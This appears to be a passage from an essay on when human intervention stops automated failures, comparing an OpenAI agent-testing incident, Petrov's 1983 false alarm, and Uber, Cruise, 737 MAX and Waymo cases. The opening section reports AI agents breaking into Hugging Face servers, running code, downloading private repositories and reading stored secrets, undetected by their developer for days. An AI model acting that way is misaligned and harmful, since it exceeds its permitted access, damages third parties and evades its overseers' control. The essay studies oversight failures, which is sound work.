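Waymo at least knew which cars were asking for help. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI took more than a week to realise that the agents were its own. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, and Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, give these dates:

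- 11 July: The agents attacked Hugging Face. The company ended the attack two days after detecting it.
- 16 July: Hugging Face publicly disclosed an attack by autonomous agents, without knowing whose they were. OpenAI got in touch, apparently to ask whether it was affected too.
- 19 July: OpenAI discovered an attack on one of its own internal systems, connected it with its tests, and began to revoke the affected credentials.
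- 20 July: OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials it had found. Hugging Face had already done so, and OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident.

OpenAI made a public statement the next day. Hugging Face had noticed the attack and contained it on its own servers, but it couldn't switch off the agents. OpenAI could, but was slower to notice. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alerts can't help until an alert reaches the staff.

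Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets stored in OpenAI's systems.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) claims that the company's production safeguards would have detected the agents' behaviour as unsafe. If so, OpenAI already had a tool that could have alerted somebody, but did not benefit from it during its own tests. This is OpenAI's judgement after the event, and the outside review doesn't settle the question of late detection. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to examine only 7 to 13 July. The week in which OpenAI failed to trace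 the attack falls almost entirely outside that period.

### An officer who doubted the alarm

In most of these cases, an earlier or better intervention would have reduced the harm. On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov may have prevented harm by refusing to accept an alarm. He was on duty at the Soviet command centre for Oko, a satellite system for detecting American missile launches. According to the National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov* (2020), the system reported that the United States had launched five missiles, and Petrov correctly judged the report to be false.

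Petrov later explained that a real attack would hardly begin with five missiles and that ground radar had not confirmed the launch. This was good reasoning. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the chance of an American attack on a given night was 1 in 10,000 and the chance of a false alarm was 1 in 1,000. If Oko detected every attack, only about one alarm in eleven would be real. If also only one attack in a hundred would begin with so few missiles, while false alarms typically showed only a few, the chance that this alarm was real would fall to about 1 in 1,000.

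Popular accounts simplify what Petrov did. NTI's *The Man Who Saved the World* describes an officer with a gut feeling who paused despite protocol. RFE/RL notes that his orders were to pass the warning up the chain of command. Rather than ignore the alarm, he reported to his superiors and told them he believed it was false.

Researchers who accept Petrov's account still disagree about how much his decision mattered. He had no authority to launch missiles, and the officers and political leaders above him might also have doubted a warning that radar did not confirm. His decision removed one possible path to nuclear war, but nobody can show that war would have happened without it.

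His case shows that trainers should not turn every safety response into a habit. An operator beside a metal press can safely learn to stop it at the first sign of trouble, because a needless stop does little harm. An officer who had learned to confirm every missile alarm just as quickly could have helped to start a war. The careful response for him was to look for independent evidence before anyone acted.

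### The cases compared

| Case | Time available | What failed | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalator | Over 20 minutes | Riders didn't decide to stop it, or didn't know how | One person pressing the button |
| Uber | 2 to 4 seconds for an attentive operator | The operator didn't notice; the car misinterpreted the pedestrian and delayed braking | An attentive operator, a second one, or Volvo's emergency braking |
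| Cruise | About 0.05 seconds between stopping and moving again | The car misinterpreted the collision | Waiting for approval before moving |
| 737 MAX | Minutes | Crews had trouble interpreting the fault; the Ethiopian crew's action didn't solve the problem | Realistic tests of pilots' responses, clearer priorities and a safer design |
| Waymo | Minutes | People couldn't decide quickly enough | Fewer questions, or a safer place to wait for an answer |
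| OpenAI | Days | OpenAI didn't notice what its agents were doing | Monitoring during tests |
| Petrov | Minutes | Oko misinterpreted its data, but Petrov did not accept the result | Nothing more was necessary |

Training could plausibly have helped the escalator riders, the Uber operator and the pilots. The Cruise car moved before the assistants were connected, so training could not have helped them stop it. It would have helped Waymo's assistants only if it made them answer faster.

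### Hindsight, near misses and rates

Readers of an accident report know how the story ends, which makes the warning signs look clearer than they were. In the 1970s, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff asked people to estimate how likely each possible outcome of a historical event had been. Those who had been told the actual outcome rated it as more likely than those who hadn't, a tendency called hindsight bias.

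One way to guard against hindsight is to ask what people knew before the accident. Uber's operators had occasionally met pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, and the company's training covered them, so it is fair to criticise software that didn't account for them. The problem with Boeing's assumption was also foreseeable, because a joint study by the FAA and the industry found in 2002 that existing methods of assessing human error were not very satisfactory.

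Cruise's staff had a better case for claiming hindsight bias. Some of them called it an "insane hypothetical" to expect the taxi to keep track of a pedestrian through a collision with another car. Koopman replies that the pedestrian might equally have seen the other car coming and run back into the taxi's lane. That would have been fairly ordinary, and the taxi would have needed to anticipate it. The warning signs at OpenAI that Axios reports are harder to judge without knowing how many similar signs proved harmless.

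Accident reports also leave out most near misses. Investigators learned about the earlier Lion Air flight because the same aircraft crashed afterwards, and the press covered the second escalator incident partly because a man had died there. People may have stopped that escalator many times before without making the news.

Some near misses appear in other records. *Nuclear weapons, AI and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) uses declassified documents to reconstruct a series of false missile warnings in the United States, none of which led to a nuclear launch. But if one had started a nuclear war, there might be no historians to study it, so the record of false alarms is bound to make people's judgement look reliable.

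Companies can record near misses as they happen. Uber asked its operators to label each takeover as critical or routine, so it could have estimated how often operators prevented a crash. The labels depend on the operator's judgment, but they would show more than a list of collisions.

A single case isn't enough to calculate how often interventions fail, because a rate also requires the number of times an intervention was needed. Adding up the cases in the table doesn't help, because they were chosen to illustrate different failures.

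Uber's test cars had driven the route of the Tempe crash about 50,000 times, with this one fatal crash. If the trips were independent and equally risky, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one fatal crash in 9,000 trips to one in 2 million. Even this range may exaggerate the danger, because investigators counted the trips on this route only after somebody had died there. The range also doesn't show how often operators failed to intervene, since they may not have needed to on most trips.
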